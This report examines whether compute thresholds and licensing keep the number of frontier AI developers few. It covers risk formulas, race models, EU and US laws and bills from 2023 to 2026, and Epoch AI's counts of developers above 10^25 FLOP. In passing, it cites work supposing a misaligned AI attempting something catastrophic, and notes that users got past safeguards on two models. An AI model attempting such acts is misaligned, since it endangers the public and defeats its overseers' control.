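# Whether licensing and compute thresholds keep the number of frontier AI developers small over time

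## Why would anyone want few frontier developers, and how could a bar or a licence keep them few?

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 governments have passed or proposed rules specifically for these developers, mostly identifying them by how much computation they use in training. Some people who worry about catastrophic accidents would also like the number of frontier developers to stay small, and a rule that makes entry harder looks like a way to keep it small. It is far from clear that this works, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve every year, so training that one company can afford today may be affordable for many a few years later.

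### Training compute and the bar

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. Each FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Its example is Nvidia's A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 530,000 of these chips for a week, or about 41,000 for three months. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at top speed.

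OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 10,000 times as much, and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, is the largest known to Epoch AI in 2026. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Most such figures are estimates. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often works backwards from test scores. When it tried this method on models of known size, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model near a legal threshold on the wrong side of it.

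A compute threshold, or bar, is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, a presumption of risk or a licence requirement applies. A fixed bar stays at the same number of FLOP until someone changes it. A frontier-relative bar is defined by its distance from the largest training run to date, so it rises as the largest runs grow.

The term "frontier model" also has a fixed and a moving sense. Belfield uses it for models that are the largest yet in training compute and that may threaten national security. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. GPT-4 was a frontier model by Belfield's definition when it came out, but it stopped being one long ago. Grok-3 remains a frontier model under the California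 act for as long as the threshold is unchanged, even if it comes to look ordinary. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This report uses the more general term "qualifying developer" for an organisation that has trained at least one model above whichever bar is in question.

### Why fewer might be safer

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that engineers, who mostly learn from failure, can't do so once an AI system is capable enough, because the first badly aligned system to operate at a dangerous level would leave nobody alive to fix the mistake. If he is right, every developer that reaches that level makes its own "first critical try", and everyone's survival depends on all of them getting it right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this argument to states, and describes several competing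 powers each accepting a real risk of losing control as "global Russian roulette".

Suppose each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of causing an uncorrectable failure, independently of the others. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2% chance each, five developers give about 9.6% and thirty give about 45.5%. To bring thirty developers down to the risk of five, each would have to cut its own chance to about 0.34%, roughly a sixth of what it was. The sixth developer adds 1.8 percentage points of risk and the thirtieth adds 1.1, so the argument for limiting the number of developers is strongest while there are still few.

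Nobody has measured the 2%. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% overall chance of catastrophe. If five developers posed equal and independent risks, that would be about 4.4% each. However, Bengio was judging AI as a whole and did not assume a particular number of companies.

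Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that one developer's success or failure gives no information about another's. The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same however many developers there are. If the developers all use nearly the same methods, with the same hidden flaw, they succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case thirty developers carry the same 2% risk as one.

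People also learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, applies the same formula to the many AI subsystems inside one company but calls it naive. Developers who catch one system attempting something catastrophic will monitor the rest more closely. The same should mostly hold between companies if they hear about each other's near misses. Both corrections lower the formula's total.

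Competition works the other way, by raising *p* itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and only the winner builds the AI. There is one attempt however many teams enter, so the number of teams can affect the risk only through corner-cutting. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero where μ is at least *en*. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is how much a team minds a rival winning (from 0 to 1), and μ is how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but with five teams it is 60%. However, if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and the winner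 of a bigger field is less likely to be weak.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which labs divide their chips between research and other uses and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan holds the industry's total danger at any given speed constant as labs are added, so these increases come from racing alone. When each extra lab also adds its own danger, total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. The model can support the finding that risk rises with the number of labs, but the percentages themselves mean little because the 75% is an input borrowed from a scenario.

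However, the model also weakens the case for relying on a small number of labs. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a speed rule that binds all three lowers it to 6%. The model's equations imply that a single lab with no rivals would choose to go that slowly. Several labs would do the same if they published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research adds. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal.

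A larger field can also be more dangerous even if no developer is reckless or in a hurry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning agents can launch a risky initiative, and each acts on its own judgment, the initiative goes ahead too often because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. Suppose a planned model is in fact dangerous and each developer has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% with five developers and 96% with thirty.

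Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), however, warns that merging projects concentrates power and makes a coup easier, and its tentative best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good. It also argues that fewer projects would mean fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. The paper compares one project with several, so it offers little evidence on how five developers would compare with thirty.

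The case for keeping the number of developers small depends heavily on failures that nobody can undo. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, but a society can recover and learn from harm on that scale. For such harm, an extra AI developer is more like an extra chemical plant, which adds some expected damage and which governments usually regulate without worrying much about how many plants there are.

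### Four instruments

Suppose five developers are already above the bar and a well-funded sixth wants to join them. What happens next depends on the kind of rule in force.

Under a threshold that triggers duties, a new developer can still train a frontier model as long as it meets those duties. SB 53 works this way and doesn't require developers to ask permission. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and one with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Such a rule can keep a developer out only if compliance costs too much. Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of the cost of development, and he thought single training runs would soon cost billions of dollars. A few developers might stop just short of the threshold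 to avoid the duties, which would lower the number above it but change little about what they can build. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that regulators should look at more closely, not as a way to limit the number of developers.

A licence is official permission that a firm needs before it may train or release a model. It can be open to everyone who meets a standard, with no limit on how many firms qualify. In Belfield's sketch of how this might come about, regulators would approve each frontier training run in advance, as they do rocket launches, and only companies that accept oversight could amass enough advanced chips. An open licence reduces the number of developers by refusing some applicants and by deterring others with the cost of meeting the standard. How far it does so depends on the standard. The licence amounts to a ban if nobody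 can meet it, and does little more than make firms report and wait for approval if every serious applicant can.

Alternatively, the government can issue a fixed number of licences, as some cities do for taxis. With five licences, a sixth developer has to wait until a holder gives one up, however safe its plans are. This limits the number of developers directly, but someone has to choose the five and then shield them from competition. The most extreme version is a single licence. Belfield's joint project of the United States, its allies and companies comes close to this, since it would eventually absorb the remaining projects.

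A ban on AI development above a set threshold is also a direct limit, and it sets the lawful number of developers there to zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty with a ban of this kind. Such a ban does not limit how many developers work just below the threshold, which matters if models at that level become dangerous.

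### Three counts

"How many?" can refer to three different numbers.

One count is the number of models above the bar. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, with 22 more that it could not rule out. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, made 13 of the 33. This count rises whenever a company trains another large model, even if the number of companies stays the same. Epoch AI has also projected that more than 200 notable models will be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030, but that does not imply 200 developers. The model count still has some bearing on safety, because if every new model is a new chance of failure, the *n* in the formula should be the number of models.

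A threshold or a licence acts on the number of developers above the bar. Regulators can count these developers fairly accurately, at least those that report honestly and train on chips the authorities know about.

The argument from first tries concerns a third number, the number of developers able to build a dangerous model. It may be smaller than the number above the bar, if models of that size turn out to be harmless, or it may be larger. California's legislators allowed for a larger number in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky guesses that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how some developers of dangerous models might escape any bar. Chips spread through smuggling and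 ordinary trade, and better methods of distributed training, which splits one run across many sites, would let large runs go ahead on hardware no government tracks. No list of these developers exists, and, as *The Closing Window* also points out, nobody knows what a system will be able to do before someone trains it.

For each of the three, it matters whether the count is cumulative or active. A cumulative count includes everyone who has ever crossed the bar, so it never falls. SB 53 produces a cumulative count because it covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Epoch AI's list does too, since the start-up Inflection keeps its place for a model of 10²⁵ FLOP whatever it does afterwards. An active count includes only developers still training at that level, and it can fall when they merge, run out of money or lose interest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)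 gives a rough idea of the active field by estimating the computing capacity of five top frontier developers, though Epoch AI chose those five and did not try to find every active developer. An active count is the better guide to how many new attempts a given year will bring, but it leaves out the finished models of developers that have quit, which other people can still run or steal.

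## Which laws and bills set a bar between 2023 and 2026, and where?

Almost all the compute thresholds that governments adopted or proposed in these years are either 10²⁵ FLOP, in the European Union, or 10²⁶ FLOP, in the United States. The American number comes from a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months, and three states and several bills in Congress have since reused it. None of the measures below that are now in force requires developers to hold a licence, though a Senate bill from the first week of December 2026 would.

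| Measure | Bar | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notification within two weeks; presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training; yearly audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
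| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶, closed models only | Licence to export the model's weights | The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; published risk plan for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Same as California | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
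| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as California | Similar to California, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; risk plans and audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026 text) | 10²⁶, with two higher tiers set by revenue and spending | Reports for all; audits and registration for large developers; licensed outside verifiers for the largest | Not law; its sponsor has revised it |
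| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Classified test of cyber capability | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release | In force |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | "Most advanced capabilities", no published figure | Duty to prevent catastrophic harm; government power to block release | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced AI models | Government approval before release | Newly introduced |

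### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the results of its safety tests and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers set during training, which a thief could use to run the model). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. These thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

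The order gave no reason for choosing 10²⁶. The threshold was nearly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, the largest model released at the time, and no publicly known model had crossed it. At the rate the largest training runs were growing, they would reach it in roughly a year. Developers would therefore have had to tell the government about the next generation of models, but not existing ones.

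About six weeks later, European negotiators settled on 10²⁵, only half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The European Commission said at the time that this threshold captured the most advanced models, which it believed were GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated the largest Gemini of that generation at about 5 × 10²⁵. Inflection's second model was almost exactly at the threshold, and Google's older PaLM 2 was slightly below it.

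The European and US thresholds differ tenfold because Europe wanted to regulate the top models already on the market, while the United States wanted to be told about the next ones. Neither threshold is based on a measurement showing that danger begins there. Both work better as an initial filter, in Heim and Koessler's sense, than as a boundary between safe and unsafe models.

### What the European bar does

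Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk, meaning that its failures could do damage across the EU market. Its provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

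The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure for models that cross the 10²⁵ bar. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the bar or learning that it will, so the deadline can fall before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the bar, using criteria in an annex to the act, and the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this class, which will give outsiders an official count of the models but not of their developers.

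The EU amended the act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July. The Omnibus deals largely with a separate part of the act, the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's consolidated text labels passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and Article 52 has no label. The compute threshold also appears unchanged. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the European threshold with the Illinois law of the same summer and gives it as 10²⁵.

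The act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that finds the duties too heavy can keep its model off the EU market and continue training, so the act does little directly to limit the number of developers worldwide.

### How 10²⁶ spread to the states

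California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The bill covered models that passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity measures and the means to shut the model down completely before it started training. It would also have faced yearly outside audits and fines of up to 10% of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

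SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped most of what had made the earlier bill controversial, including the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duties before training. It also lowered the maximum fine to $1 million per violation and replaced the $100 million cost condition with the heavier tier for developers with revenue above $500 million. Revenue doesn't affect who counts as a frontier developer, so a company with $600 million in revenue and no model above 10²⁶ has no duties under SB 53. A developer with a model above 10²⁶ and almost no revenue must file the transparency and incident reports, but doesn't need a risk plan.

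New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially further from California's law than the version that took its place. As the legislature first passed it, the act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) judge that the remaining differences between the two states' laws are minor but meaningful, and that the convergence matters more.

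The amended act sets the same two thresholds as California's, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and carries fines of $1 million and $3 million. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, an office in the Department of Financial Services is responsible for implementing it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

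Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as following the same template as the other two, with the same two levels. Each large frontier developer must have an independent auditor check its compliance every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and renew it annually.

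The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway. That seems right for the large American companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that would widen this standard.

Like California's law, the New York and Illinois laws leave new developers free to enter. The Illinois audit is probably the most demanding duty in the three laws, but the auditor checks compliance and cannot close the company.

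### The FRONTIER Act and its tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two committees that day. The bill defines a frontier model much as California does, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and sorts their developers by size.

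The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers into tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier, so a start-up that spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not count as large.

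Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model when it releases it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to report at least every six months on whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier applying this standard could not pass a company that faithfully follows a poor plan, although an auditor could.

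The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. This power goes further than anything in the state laws because it could stop a developer during training. But each order would cover only one model and would expire, so the power is poorly suited to keeping the number of developers small.

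The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious frontier AI bills in Congress on 4 December, none of which does so. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

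An older Senate bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would also require a federal check before models go on the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that would be compulsory for developers above a compute threshold. Hashim and colleagues do not include the bill in their list of serious contenders.

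### Bars with no number of FLOP

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets its bar by how well a model can carry out cyber operations, not by training compute. It directs security agencies to build a classified test of this ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

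In principle, a capability test measures what regulators care about more directly than a FLOP count does. But nobody outside government can tell where the bar is set, which makes it hard to count the developers above it. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that "covered frontier model" has no public definition and that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The White House finalised the details of the voluntary scheme in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

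The arrangement may also be less than fully voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got past their safeguards. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had to take both offline entirely for more than two weeks. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If they are right, the United States already has something like a licence in practice, though the order behind this practice disclaims any authority to create one.

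Senate negotiators have also not named a compute threshold in public so far. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, describes a draft covering models with "the most advanced capabilities" and names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps.

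The talks had stalled by the end of that month. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. The draft is not one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues treated as serious in December.

### Who would need a licence

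Of these measures, the MONITOR Act comes closest to what people usually mean by licensing AI. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which a developer needs approval before releasing one. Each new model would need its own approval. As they describe it, the Act does not cap the number of licences. Requiring a licence to release a model also does not by itself prevent anyone from training one and using it in-house.

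The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, would have required a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most other countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. Models whose weights were already public were exempt. The rule did not restrict who could train such a model in the United States, so it would have limited where frontier models went more than how many American companies built them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

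The FRONTIER Act also requires licences, but for outside verifiers; the developers themselves only have to register. To assess very large developers, a verifier must convince the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. Under the July text, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not let officials reject a complete one because they think the developer is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, while a developer in this tier has by definition spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. A court could also order the developer to comply, which would mean filing the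 statement.

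## How many developers crossed the bars between 2023 and 2026?

By the middle of 2025, twelve developers had announced a model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and between one and three had passed 10²⁶. These are outside researchers' estimates, since no government appears to have published a count. There is much less evidence for the year and a half since then. At least twelve developers, and probably somewhat more, have now reached 10²⁵, and a reasonable guess for 10²⁶ is about five.

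### Twelve developers at 10²⁵

The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from only twelve developers. The table shows each developer's first model to reach the European bar. The compute figures are Epoch AI's, and the dates are when the companies announced the models.

| Developer | First model at 10²⁵ or more | Unveiled | Estimated FLOP | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time |
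| Inflection (US) | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | The company's own figure |
| Google (US) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Test scores and hardware details |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Size of model and dataset |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Training cost and chip rental prices |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Test scores |
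| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Size of model and dataset |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Size of model and dataset |
| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Size of model and dataset |
| xAI (US) | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Size of model and dataset |
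| Huawei (China) | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Size of model and dataset |

Seven of the twelve developers are American and three are Chinese. OpenAI made eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is more than half. Aramco, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei made one each.

Sorting the same 33 models by the year in which companies unveiled them gives a rough history of both counts.

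| Period | Models at 10²⁵ or more, running total | Developers ever at 10²⁵ or more | Developers that unveiled such a model in the period | Developers ever above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 22 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| First half of 2025 | 33 | 12 | 6 | 1 to 3 |

Most of the growth in developers came in 2024, when eight joined the original three. In the first half of 2025 companies unveiled another eleven models, but Huawei was the only new developer. The number of models therefore rose by half in six months, while the number of developers rose by 9%. Anyone judging by the number of models would have badly overestimated how crowded the field was becoming.

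Six months is too short to establish that entry had slowed, though. Companies usually announce a model some time after training it, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out, so some runs from early 2025 may be missing. The model count also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI's rule is to exclude new releases built on a model already on the list, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 have their own entries even though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Dropping both would leave 31 models and the same twelve developers.

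The number of developers that unveiled a model in each period is the closest measure here of how many were active. It fell from eleven in 2024 to six in the first half of 2025: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Huawei. Meta is included only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its compute.

But six is probably too low, because a developer can easily go half a year without a major release. Mistral and Zhipu each released a second model above the bar in the summer of 2024. Over the full year to June 2025, the active count is eight, or nine with ByteDance, whose Doubao-pro went through several versions in 2024 and is hard to date. Inflection, Aramco and Nvidia drop out of the count. Inflection is the clearest case of a developer that had really stopped, since Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

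These counts would be quite different if the bar were slightly higher. Going by the largest estimate for each developer, twelve are at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, eight at or above 2 × 10²⁵, five at or above 5 × 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁶. Doubling the European bar of 10²⁵ would therefore have removed a third of the developers.

Inflection, Aramco and Huawei are all within about 10% of the bar, and it isn't clear that Inflection crossed it. The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Inflection gave exactly that round number for Inflection-2. It also reported that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI still put Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵, assuming that a better model had taken at least as much compute as its predecessor.

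### Estimating compute that a developer has not disclosed

When a developer discloses the size of a model and of its training data, its training compute is easy to calculate. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure on the list.

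For GPT-4 and Grok-2, Epoch AI estimated training compute from the hardware instead. It multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run to get a maximum, then reduced that figure because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it worked from cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. That range is nearly a factor of ten wide, but all of it is above the European bar.

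If a developer reveals none of this, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it takes models of known compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. It then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across tests. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, which do better on tests partly by using extra compute when they answer. It also avoided the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the comparison models came out and the estimate would probably have been too high.

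The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The individual results are more worrying for a count of developers, because the method put two of the five models in Epoch AI's test that were really below 10²⁵ FLOP above it. It estimated 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama-3 70B (true figure 6.3 × 10²⁴) and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba (true figure 7.9 × 10²⁴). If Alibaba had not disclosed its numbers, it might have been wrongly counted as a thirteenth developer.

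The count of twelve developers is much more certain than the count of 33 models, except for the three companies almost exactly at the bar. Each of the twelve has at least one model for which Epoch AI had evidence besides test scores, such as a dataset size or a training cost. Ten of the 33 models carry Epoch AI's lowest confidence label, "speculative", but all ten come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have other models above the bar. Removing those ten would leave 23 models and all twelve developers on the list.

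### Developers that may be missing

The larger uncertainty is which developers are missing from the list. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It examined other known developers only briefly. To find less familiar ones, it searched public leaderboards, including two that focus on China, for models scoring at least as well as the weakest models it knew to be above 10²⁵. This search would miss a developer that used a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model.

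The 22 further models that Epoch AI could not rule out would add fewer than 22 developers. The video generator Seedance would add none, because its maker, ByteDance, is already counted, while Kling, another video generator, would add Kuaishou.

Several large companies had no model on the list. Microsoft had enough chips to train one, but Epoch AI reviewed all its releases and put none above the bar. Amazon has no model on the list either, and it was not among the seven companies that Epoch AI reviewed most closely. DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese start-ups, is also absent. By its own figures, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European bar.

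A search also can't find a model whose existence its developer has kept secret. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) introduced Epoch AI's dataset of models above 10²³ FLOP in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, where they acknowledge that they don't know how many such models they missed. They also say it would be useful to identify the organisations capable of building large models, but they did not do so, and the report therefore gives no figure for the number of developers able to build a dangerous model.

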